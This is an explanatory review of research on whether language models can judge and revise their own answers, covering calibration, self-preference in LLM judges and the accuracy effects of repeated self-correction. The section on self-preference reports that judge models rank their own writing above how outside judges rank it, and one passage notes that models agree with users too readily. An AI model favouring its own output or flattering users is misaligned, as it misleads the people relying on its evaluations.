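*The Riddle of Reflection* (Abhinav P M, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested self-evaluation on 96 traditional riddles in each of seven Indian languages. One Hindi riddle, whose answer is a map, describes something with roads but no cars, forests but no trees and cities but no houses. Five models answered the riddles under seven kinds of prompt. Each model then received every riddle again with its own answer and had to judge whether that answer was correct, replying "Yes" or "No".

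| Model | Answers that were right | Right answers endorsed | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers among those endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 100% | 4.3% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.7% | 99.6% | 7.7% | 28% |
| Mistral Saba | 18.2% | 86.3% | 43.6% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.1% | 96.6% | 10.4% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0% | 95.7% | 42.1% | 15% |

The last column follows from the other three. Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed all of its right answers, but a model that always said "Yes" would do the same. It rejected only 4.34% of its wrong answers. Out of 1,000 answers, about 391 would be right and 609 wrong, and the model would reject only 26 of the wrong ones. Keeping only the endorsed answers would raise accuracy from 39% to 40%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers endorsed and the share of wrong answers rejected, was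 52%, compared with 50% for always saying "Yes".

Abhinav P M and colleagues conclude that models with higher accuracy are worse at recognising their own mistakes. Five models are too few to establish this, and Llama 4 Maverick was poor at both answering questions and recognising its mistakes. Each model also judged a different set of wrong answers. The weaker models may have rejected more because their mistakes were easier to spot, as Kadavath and colleagues found with answers from smaller models. To compare the models as judges, researchers would have to give them all the same answers.

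The grading may also exaggerate the failure. An answer had to match the reference to count as correct, but a riddle can have a second valid solution, and a model that endorsed it would be marked wrong. This is unlikely to explain most of the wrong answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed. The models are all from 2025, though, and they were asked for a one-word verdict.

### Turning written answers into options

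Since models are often well calibrated on listed options, a researcher can try to turn a checkable open question into a listed-answer question. In *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had a model write four answers to a question, removed duplicates and labeled the rest with letters. For a question about what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the options might be that the seeds grow in your stomach or that they pass through your body. The model then chose a letter. The probability of that letter does not depend on the answer's length or wording.

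An exam question has exactly one right option, but a list of options written by a model may have several or none. If several are right, the model may divide its probability among them and give none a high confidence. If all are wrong, the model still has to choose one, and may give it a high confidence. The order of the options can also affect the choice, although averaging over all orders made little difference in these tests.

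Ren and colleagues added a "none of the above" option for cases where every listed answer is wrong. They also tried asking a yes-or-no question about each answer separately, as P(True) does, and a hybrid method in which the model picks an answer from the list and then evaluates that answer separately. The results below are for PaLM 2 Large, a 2023 Google model, on TruthfulQA.

| Method | Chosen answer right | AUROC |
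|---|---|---|
| Length-corrected probability of the answer | 52.8% | 0.50 |
| Choice among options | 58.3% | 0.53 |
| Choice among options, with "none of the above" | 58.1% | 0.73 |
| Yes-or-no question about each answer | 59.1% | 0.74 |
| Hybrid, with "none of the above" | 58.1% | 0.75 |

Ren and colleagues found that presenting answers as lettered options helped the model choose, but the probability of the chosen letter hardly distinguished right choices from wrong ones. Adding "none of the above" largely fixed this. The same option had damaged calibration in the multiple-choice tests of Kadavath and colleagues, where models picked it too rarely. Ren and colleagues only needed the model to give the option more probability when the others were wrong, even if it didn't pick it.

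The yes-or-no question estimated confidence almost as well without a list of answers. With GPT-3, choosing from a list gave more correct answers than the yes-or-no question (72% against 68%), but every form of self-evaluation had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.52, no better than chance. Ren and colleagues could not test "none of the above" on GPT-3 because its interface returned too few probabilities.

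### The same answer from the model and from the user

The base models that Kadavath and colleagues tested had no way to distinguish their own words from anyone else's, but a chat model can use the markers in its chat template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used these markers to test whether a model is more confident in an answer just because the answer appears to be its own.

In one version of their experiment, the user asks a multiple-choice question, the answer appears in the model's turn, and the user then asks how confident the model is. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the answer. The researchers tested all four options in both versions, so many of the answers in the model's turn were ones it would not have chosen. Because both versions use the same answers, a difference in confidence can't be explained by the model finding its own mistakes more plausible.

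The table shows how much higher the models' confidence in an answer was, in percentage points, when it was presented as their own. The first three columns of figures are averages over six open models.

| Way of reading confidence | MMLU, with options | MMLU, without options | Grade-school mathematics | GPT-5.2 on MMLU, with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.5 | 19.5 | 7.6 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 16.5 | 10.1 | 11.2 |
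| Expressions from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 19.6 | 13.5 | 22.2 |

The gap persists without listed options, so the bias affects checkable open questions too. The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. On MMLU with options, Qwen3 30B stated percentages 35 points higher for its own answers, while Llama 3.1 70B stated percentages only 1.5 points higher for its own. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording ("your answer" versus "the answer"), so the gap reflects the whole framing, not only the turn markers.

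Models often agree with users too readily, which would have produced the opposite result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that it was sure of it. That evidence was worthless in this experiment because the researchers had chosen the answers.

Their remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. On MMLU with options, this lowered the ECE by an average of 10 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 26 for verbal expressions, with no further training. But anything that lowers confidence tends to reduce the ECE in this test. Only one option in four is right, so the average confidence should be 25%, and it was higher even for the user's answers. On MMLU without options, the reductions were smaller, at 6, 15 and 18 points. The researchers measured calibration but not AUROC, so the remedy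 may make a model less overconfident without making it better at spotting its wrong answers.

### Preference for one's own writing

When a model evaluates its own answer to a judgement question, it may only repeat the preference that shaped the answer. A model that favours long, cautious replies will tend to write one and, if it rates the reply by the same preference, give it a high score, whether or not readers share that preference. In the factoring example, by contrast, the judge's preferences don't affect whether 89 × 97 equals 8,633.

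Ren and colleagues also applied their methods to summaries of Reddit posts. Every form of self-evaluation had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.55, so the model's confidence hardly distinguished good summaries from bad ones. However, the quality labels came from a reward model that agreed with human ratings 71% of the time. Label noise pulls AUROC toward 0.5, so the model's self-evaluation may have been somewhat better than these figures suggest.

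Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test judgement questions, but other studies have looked at self-preference, the tendency of a model used as a judge to favour its own writing. A judge may pick its own answer because that answer is better, so how often it does this is a poor measure of self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) therefore treats adjusting for answer quality as central.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge model gives its own medical answer with the rank that outside judges give the same answer. If a model puts its answer first and the others put it third on average, the difference is two ranks, however good the answer is. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, even after corrections for the order of the answers and for how generous each judge was. Merits that the outside judges missed might explain this result for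 a single judge, but are unlikely to explain it for all of them.

Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt did not weaken the bias. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by about 8%, although one would expect it to increase. Hiding the names would therefore do very little to reduce the bias.

One possible reason is that judges respond more to the text than to the name. *Who Judges Matters* cites research that links self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model, whether or not a name is attached. However, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling answers as the judge's own or as another's biases its verdicts in both directions.

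The strength of self-preference varies between models. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that process both images and text, and all of them favoured their own output. The bias was relatively strong in Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak in GPT-4o. Models based on Qwen also tended to favour one another, with a positive bias in nine of twelve pairings. A related model used as a second judge may therefore share some of the first model's preferences.

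### Asking about effort and ability

Asking a model how hard a task was may reveal more than asking whether its answer is right. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models complete 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other scales. Three of those six concerned competence (effort, understanding and ability), and the other three concerned feelings or motives, such as how pleasant the task was.

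Ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did, while ratings of feelings and motives added little. On the harder tasks, the best of the seven scales had an AUROC 7 to 9 points higher than confidence on average. This overstates the gain a user could expect, because the best scale was picked after seeing the results and so could not do worse than confidence. But effort was the strongest single addition to confidence for models of all kinds, so selection does not explain the whole advantage.

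Effort predicted failure best on reasoning tasks, while ability or confidence predicted it best on factual recall tasks. This makes sense because recalling a wrong name takes no more effort than recalling the right one. Failure was harder to predict on subjective tasks than on objective ones.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues take no position on whether the ratings reflect real self-monitoring. A model could give a high effort rating because the question looks difficult, without access to how it reached its answer. But the effort ratings still predicted failure after they controlled for the length of the text and for outside ratings of difficulty. Larger models also reported less effort on the same tasks, which suggests the ratings depend on the model as well as the question.

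Models could also decline to answer after considering their likely confidence, effort or ability. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to answer every hard question, it got 28% right. Among the questions it chose to answer, its accuracy was 35% after it considered confidence, 39% after effort and 42% after all three. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed between 52% and 53% throughout because it rarely declined. Its ratings helped predict which questions it would fail, but it didn't act on them.

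### Training with critiques

Zong and colleagues first asked four models to criticise their own confidence over five rounds. In each round, the models reconsidered the question, their reasoning and any gaps in it, then gave a new confidence estimate. Calibration and AUROC became worse on factual questions and improved only slightly on mathematics. Llama's confidence fell from round to round, while Qwen's rose on the same benchmarks. Repeated self-criticism seems to have amplified each model's existing tendency.

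The CritiCal method trains a smaller model on critiques from GPT-4o. GPT-4o sees a question, the smaller model's reasoning and confidence, and a reference solution, then explains whether the confidence is too high or too low. In one example, the smaller model gives a wrong answer with 50% confidence, and GPT-4o points out the uncertainty in the reasoning and suggests about 20%. The smaller model learns to write such critiques from 2,000 examples.

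On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, training a small DeepSeek model on critiques lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.261 to 0.176. Training it on suggested confidence scores without explanations lowered the error only to 0.235 at best. Critiques made almost no difference on simple factual questions, where there is little reasoning to criticise. A model trained on the yes-or-no questions also became better calibrated on mathematics problems, so it had learned more than how often it was right on one kind of question.

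Much of the improvement in ECE may come from better answers, though. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on the yes-or-no questions rose from 58.5% to 66.8%. In an overconfident model, a gain of 8.3 points lowers the ECE by about 0.083 even if confidence doesn't change, which is close to the total reduction of 0.085. AUROC also rose, from 0.56 to 0.63, which suggests the confidence became somewhat more informative.

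On the mathematics problems, the same model's AUROC rose from 0.27 to 0.33 when it trained on problems of that kind. Even after training, the model tended to give wrong answers more confidence than right ones, so reversing its confidence ranking would have identified its mistakes better.

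## When revising without new information raises accuracy

When a model revises its answers without new information, it can only use its own judgement to decide which ones to change. Models judge many of their own wrong answers to be correct, so a second attempt may well be less accurate than the first.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested methods that earlier studies had reported to work. Their questions included GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions. The model answered a question, then reviewed its answer for problems and answered again in light of the review, for up to two rounds.

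| Model and questions | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | Stopping once the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column shows where the earlier gains came from. Those studies compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising as soon as the model was right, so revision could never make a right answer wrong. This method has little practical use because it requires already having the correct answers.

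The stopping rule also reveals that an answer was wrong, which would help even someone guessing at random. Replacing each rejected CommonsenseQA answer with a random untried option would correct half of the wrong answers within two rounds. Such guessing alone would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. After two rounds of review, accuracy was always lower than for the first answers, but the size of the drop varied a lot. With the best prompt, GPT-4 Turbo lost half a percentage point on each set of questions, or one question in 200.

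They also found that earlier comparisons did not account for the several model calls that revision uses. A fair test compares revision with other methods that use the same number of calls. On GSM8K, a method in which copies of a model debate one another reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

The other flaw was a vague first prompt. In one task, the model had to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt did not clearly ask for all of them. Revision raised the share of concepts used from 53% to 61%. With a clearer first prompt, the model used 82% without any revision, and revising that text lowered the share to 75%.

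### Finding mistakes and repairing them

Revision can fail because the model doesn't notice its mistake or because it can't fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically. For four of the five kinds, people marked the first wrong step in each solution, if there was one, and agreed with each other almost perfectly. The best model, GPT-4, found that step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in only 52.9% of solutions.

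The researchers had PaLM 2 go back to the marked step, write a different one and continue from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, and made up to 11% of right answers wrong. (A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer.) Going back to a random step corrected only 5% to 22% of wrong answers and made 7% to 16% of right answers wrong. The percentages for right answers are rough, because there were fewer than 100 right answers for each kind of puzzle.

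Tyen and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding mistakes. However, the marked steps were outside information, and they also determined which solutions PaLM 2 revised. In a simulation that included some wrong locations, revision did more good than harm for most puzzles once about 60% to 70% of the locations were correct. GPT-4 located mistakes less accurately than that.

### Accuracy after repeated revision

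After a round of revision, the right answers are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and became right. Let $a_{t-1}$ be the accuracy before the round and $a_t$ the accuracy after it. The repair rate $r$ is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the damage rate $d$ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The retention rate is $1-d$. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, use the resulting recursion:

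$$a_t = a_{t-1}(1-d) + (1-a_{t-1})\,r$$

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and when it revises, it corrects 30% of its wrong answers and changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. One round of revision lowers its accuracy to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%, even though it is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

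Accuracy stops changing when repairs and damage cancel out, so that $a^* d = (1-a^*)\,r$. Solving for $a^*$ gives the limit:

$$a^* = \frac{r}{r+d}$$

In the example, this is 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%. Subtracting $a^*$ from both sides of the recursion shows how accuracy gets there:

$$a_t = a^* + (1-r-d)^t\,(a_0 - a^*)$$

Each round multiplies the distance between accuracy and its limit of 75% by $1-r-d$, here 0.6, so accuracy goes from 80% to 78%, 76.8% and 76.1%. The limit doesn't depend on the initial accuracy $a_0$, so a model with the same rates that started at 60% would rise to 66% after one round and keep rising toward 75%.

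Revision therefore raises accuracy only if the model starts below this limit. At 80% accuracy, the repair rate must be more than four times the damage rate for revision to help, and at 95% more than nineteen times. The studies that Huang and colleagues criticised stopped revising once an answer was right, which sets the damage rate $d$ to zero and raises the limit to 100% for any repair rate above zero.

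Two studies measured these rates. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven models by asking each question again. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models, partly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. The table shows two models from each study, with break-even points calculated from the rates.

| Model and questions | First accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Break-even point | Accuracy after revision |
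|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | 84% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | 88% | 92.1% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | 94% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | 88.2% |

GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than Llama 3 8B did, but it still lost accuracy because it had so few wrong answers to correct. Llama 3.1 70B corrected a larger share of its wrong answers than Olmo did, but the share of right answers it changed to wrong ones was about four times Olmo's.

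### Are the rates constant?

The recursion is true by definition for a single round, so only later rounds can test it. Yang and colleagues (2025) estimated the rates from one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds for eight models on eight datasets. In their plots, the predicted curves stayed close to the measured ones. The researchers also gave Llama 3 8B sets of starting answers with accuracies from 0% to 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same value each time.

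The prediction assumes that the average rates stay the same from round to round, but they can change because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half of 100 wrong answers have a 60% chance of repair and the other half have none. The first round repairs 30 of them. Only 20 of the remaining 70 can be repaired, so the next round repairs 12, or 17%. At a constant rate of 30%, it would have repaired 21.

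Yang and colleagues found nearly constant rates across rounds, but they report this check only for Llama 3 8B. Their procedure also makes constant rates more likely, because the model sees only its latest answer in each round.

The formula fits the results of Huang and colleagues less well. With constant rates, accuracy can only move in one direction if a right answer is more likely than a wrong one to lead to a right answer in the next round. But GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 38 points in the first round and rose by 4 in the second.

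How often revision corrects wrong answers and makes right ones wrong also depends on the prompt. In the 2024 study, Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B three revision prompts and averaged the rates over GSM8K, MMLU and BoolQ. Asking the question again corrected 29% of wrong answers and made 9% of right ones wrong. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered these figures to 15% and 4%, and one that encouraged criticism raised them to 49% and 32%.

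These averages put the break-even point at about 76% for asking again, 79% for the confident prompt and 60% for the critical one. The critical prompt corrected the most answers, but it would help only a model that was often wrong initially. This may partly explain why Huang and colleagues, whose prompts told the model to look for problems in its answers, found larger losses. Zhang compared five prompts on BoolQ, and all five lowered the average accuracy of 11 models. A neutral prompt did the least harm, and prompts that urged the model to change its answer added more errors than corrections.

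### Revising only when confidence is low

A model doesn't have to revise every answer. If it revises only those with low confidence, it can leave most of its right answers alone. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give a formula for the gain. Let $w$ be the share of wrong answers that the model revises and $v$ the share of right answers that it revises, with $r$ and $d$ now measured among the revised answers only. The change in accuracy is

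$$\Delta = (1-a)\,w\,r - a\,v\,d$$

Suppose the model from the earlier example, with 80% accuracy, revises 70% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Revision corrects 30% of the wrong answers the model revises, a gain of 20% × 70% × 30% = 4.2 percentage points. It also makes 10% of the revised right answers wrong, a loss of 80% × 20% × 10% = 1.6 points, so accuracy rises by 2.6 points. Accuracy would fall by 2 points if the model revised every answer, and rise by 6 if it revised all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones.

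The gain is positive when $w/v$ is greater than $ad/\bigl((1-a)r\bigr)$, which is 1.33 here. Revising everything gives a ratio of 1, which lowers accuracy, and the selective policy gives 3.5, which raises it. The highest achievable ratio depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures.

Calibration matters for choosing the threshold. If an answer has a calibrated confidence of $c$, revising it changes its chance of being right by $(1-c)\,r - c\,d$. This change is positive when $c$ is below $r/(r+d)$, so the break-even accuracy, here 75%, is also the confidence below which revising helps. An overconfident model that gives every answer at least 90% confidence would never revise under this rule. If its confidence still ranked the answers well, a developer could find a good threshold by testing different values on questions with known answers.

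If a model is calibrated but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, it can only decide whether to revise all of its answers or none. For example, if the model gave 80% confidence to every answer, it would be calibrated and would correctly keep them all, but it would miss the 2.6-point gain in accuracy.

The 75% threshold is based on the assumption that repair and damage rates are the same at every level of confidence. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gives some support for this assumption. A model's stated confidence influenced whether it revised an answer, but did not predict which revisions would succeed. This held for trivia and for MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Revision raised accuracy on MNLI by 2.3 points to 73.9%, with most of the gain on the "neither" pairs.

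Selective revision has produced mixed results. *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports an overall improvement from correcting reasoning steps with confidence below 0.5. Zhang trained small classifiers to decide whether to revise, based on the first answer and measures of confidence in it. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on BoolQ was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model always revised and 86.0% with the classifier.

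On Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning, revising every answer raised Qwen3 Coder 30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier left it unchanged. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records do not show for every model that the classifiers were tuned and tested on separate questions.

The first answers in that study may also have been unusually poor. Qwen2.5 7B initially solved 22% of the GSM8K problems, while Yang and colleagues (2024) measured 92% for a chat version of the model. Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 17% to 43% on the same problems may therefore be due more to bad first attempts, such as ones with unreadable answers, than to good revisions.

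Chen and colleagues looked for cases where selective revision could raise accuracy, counting only answers that a program could read. They found two obstacles, one of which affected Qwen models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. These models changed many answers, but their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones well enough. On one set of science questions, the smaller model's confidence had an AUROC of 0.65 and would have needed about 0.84 to raise accuracy by one point.

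Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters often had more informative confidence but rarely changed an answer. Even choosing perfectly which answers to revise would have raised accuracy by at most about 3.6 points over the better of always revising and never revising. Only a 9-billion-parameter model answering trivia questions had both usable confidence and room to improve. With a revision policy fixed in advance, it gained half a point on new questions.

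### Does a short list of options limit damage?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the number of options limits the damage rate. If a model replaces a right answer with a random choice among $K$ options, the new answer is wrong with probability $(K-1)/K$. This probability is 50% for two options and 75% for four, and it approaches 100% when there are very many possible answers.

The calculation applies only to a model that guesses again without regard to its first answer. When a question has one right answer, any change away from it produces a wrong answer, however many options there are. The damage rate is therefore 100% for a model that always switches, even on yes-or-no questions, and zero for one that never switches, even on open-ended questions.

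The number of options directly affects how often changing a wrong answer corrects it. A model that replaces a wrong answer with a different option at random is certain to be right if there are two options, has a one in three chance if there are four, and has almost no chance on an open question. On yes-or-no questions, revision therefore raises accuracy exactly when the model changes more wrong answers than right ones.

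Measurements do not support the proposed limit either. Chen and colleagues expected a damage rate near 100% on GSM8K, an open task, but the smallest model they tested had a rate near zero. In the 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, the damage rate averaged 10% on yes-or-no questions, 6% on four-option questions and 4% on GSM8K, although the three sets of questions also differ in subject and difficulty.

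Revision can turn a large share of right answers wrong when a question has only five options. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after revision, so it must have changed at least about half of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, so a prompt to look for problems pushes the model toward one of them.

### Training a model to revise

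Prompts that get a model to correct more of its wrong answers usually also make it change more right answers to wrong ones, but training can improve both. Yang and colleagues rewrote ordinary training examples so that each showed a question with a first answer, followed by the correct answer. Some of the first answers were right, which taught the model to keep them, and others were wrong, which taught it to replace them. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B.

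| Training examples | GSM8K accuracy, before and after revision | Repair | Damage | BoolQ accuracy, before and after revision | Repair | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.3%, 40.3% | 17.7% | 24.8% | 63.6%, 63.8% | 42.8% | 24.2% |
| Right first answers | 30.3%, 34.2% | 8.0% | 5.4% | 53.8%, 53.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Wrong first answers | 33.1%, 42.2% | 23.2% | 19.5% | 58.8%, 41.5% | 98.9% | 98.7% |
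| Both | 36.0%, 44.2% | 18.4% | 10.1% | 62.4%, 74.0% | 57.8% | 16.3% |

When every first answer in training was wrong, the model learned to reverse nearly all of its yes-or-no answers. It could not use this shortcut on mathematics problems, where knowing that an answer is wrong does not reveal the right one.

The mixture gave the best results after revision, mainly because it reduced damage. On MMLU, it cut the damage rate from 30% to 15%, while the repair rate fell from 29% to 24%. The mixture also lowered the accuracy of first answers on GSM8K and BoolQ, so some of the gain from revision only recovered accuracy lost in the first answers. Adding ordinary examples to the mixture gave high accuracy before and after revision.

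Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, use rewards to train correction over several attempts.

### Reasoning models and newer results

Reasoning models write out long solutions before giving a final answer, and they often keep checking after they first reach a possible answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined this checking in eight models on five sets of mathematics problems. They used another language model to find each point where a solution reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the checks left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first possible answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

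The 2% is a share of all checks, many of which followed a right answer, so it understates how often checking corrects a wrong answer. If 75% of first answers are right and checking raises accuracy by 3 percentage points, it has corrected at least 12% of the wrong ones.

Kang and colleagues also trained two small models on solutions cut off at different points, from the first possible answer to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on solutions with the most checking, rather than the least, raised final accuracy by about 4 points. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better correction.

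Asking a reasoning model to revise further can still raise its accuracy. In Zhang's tests, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning corrected 48% of its wrong GSM8K answers and changed 4% of its right answers to wrong ones, raising its accuracy from 79.5% to 86.1%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which started at 92.5%, corrected 27 answers and changed 31 right answers to wrong ones. However, many of its solutions had hit a length limit, so the test does not show how it revises finished reasoning.

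The clearest gains come from problems whose answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logical formulas and asked them to assign "true" or "false" to each variable so that the whole formula is true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek V3.1's from 78.6% to 92.7%. By their counts, the five models corrected between half and all of their wrong answers and made at most 6% of their right answers wrong.

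On a harder reasoning benchmark, gains were also larger for tasks whose answers were easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This figure is less certain because language models rated how easy each task was to check. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with voting among several fresh answers, a method that beat debate in the 2023 experiments.

Revision can raise a model's accuracy even when the model can't tell which answers to change. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V3.1 rose from 13.5% to 20.0% after revision. It changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 17% of its wrong ones, but accuracy still rose because so few answers had been right at the start. At those rates, further rounds of revision would never raise accuracy above 22%.

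## Revision of chosen and written answers compared

*Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) compares how six models revise their answers to the same questions with and without options. The questions come from DisambiguationQA, which asks whom the pronouns in a sentence refer to, and a small subset of TruthfulQA. Chhikara compared the same two formats for calibration.

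The models ranged from SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, to Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial model. After the first answer, the researchers asked each question up to five more times. Each time, they showed the model its earlier replies and told it to review them, without saying whether they were right. In each round, they counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong.

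The models changed written answers more often than chosen ones, which mostly stayed the same whether they were right or wrong. Many of the early changes to written answers were corrections, but in later rounds the models increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones.

Accuracy changed much less than one might expect from these counts. The table shows the six models' average accuracy with the plainest of the three prompts.

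| Dataset and format | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisambiguationQA, written | 21.3% | 22.2% | 23.3% | 22.5% | 22.8% | 21.7% |
| DisambiguationQA, chosen | 36.5% | 35.3% | 38.2% | 37.4% | 37.5% | 38.2% |
| TruthfulQA, written | 73.3% | 71.6% | 72.5% | 72.3% | 72.5% | 72.6% |
| TruthfulQA, chosen | 57.5% | 59.5% | 61.2% | 62.3% | 61.2% | 61.9% |

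Accuracy rises and then falls only in the written answers to DisambiguationQA, and the effect is small. The published accuracies are multiples of 1/120, which implies 120 questions per model, or 720 across the six models. Together, the models had 15 more right answers after two rounds than at the start, but only 3 more after five.

On TruthfulQA, the accuracy of written answers fell in the first round and never returned to its starting level, while the accuracy of chosen answers rose by more than 4 points. With the other two prompts, accuracy after five rounds was also higher for chosen answers and lower for written ones. On DisambiguationQA, the accuracy of chosen answers rose by 1.7 points with the plain prompt but fell by about 1 point with each of the others.

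### Drift and inertia

Rahmani and colleagues attribute the results for written answers to semantic drift, in which repeated rewriting moves an answer away from the question. They attribute the results for chosen answers to "logit inertia", in which the options' probabilities rarely shift enough for the right option to overtake a wrong one the model has already picked. They inferred both explanations from the changes in the answers and tested neither. Testing for inertia, for example, would require tracking each option's probability from round to round.

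Some results fit inertia poorly. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right option on 50 of the 95 TruthfulQA questions at first and on 61 after two rounds, so it must have corrected at least 11 of its 45 wrong choices. In one published example, a question about which church all Mexicans belong to, the model first chose a wrong option, then switched to another wrong one, and reached the right one ("There is no Church that all Mexicans are members of") in the fifth round.

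The counts of changed answers also depend on how many answers were right initially, so a fair comparison needs repair and damage rates instead. Suppose a model corrects 10% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones in both formats. At the starting accuracies on TruthfulQA, it would spoil about 7 of every 100 written answers and correct 3, but spoil 6 of every 100 chosen answers and correct 4. Written answers would look less stable under revision even though the rates were the same in both formats.

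### Different graders for the two formats

A program compared the chosen letters with the answer key. GPT-4o graded the written answers for DisambiguationQA, and a language model trained to recognise truthful answers graded those for TruthfulQA. Random grading errors can make an answer's correctness appear to change between rounds when it hasn't. If a grader misgrades 5% of answers, independently in each round, its grades will differ between two rounds for 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the answers whose correctness stayed the same.

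*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), a study of how AI agents revise research reports, includes a check for this problem. Two of its authors reviewed 30 cases in which a language model had judged that a report met a requirement before revision but not after. They agreed with at least 95% of the verdicts on both versions. Rahmani and colleagues report no similar check.

The two formats also sometimes differed in which answers counted as correct. For the question about the church, "None" and many other written replies are acceptable, but only one listed option is correct. In the published example from DisambiguationQA, an engineer and a client discuss "his payment policy". The policy is the client's in the reference written answer but the engineer's in the option marked as correct. This may be only a mistake in the printed example, but if the answer keys themselves disagreed, a model would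 have to give opposite answers to be marked correct in both formats.

The choice of models also limits the findings. All six date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small. Rahmani and colleagues note that larger models may revise differently.

### Changed answers and unreadable answers

Before a reply can be graded, a program usually has to find the final answer in it. Rahmani and colleagues used a program that searched for phrases such as "The final answer is". Some of the replies they print contain no such phrase, and they do not report how often this happened.

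Graders usually count an unreadable answer as wrong. If a model runs out of space before it states its first answer, and then states a right answer when asked to revise, accuracy rises even if the model had already worked out that answer. Chen and colleagues therefore split the change in accuracy into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{changed}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} - \Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

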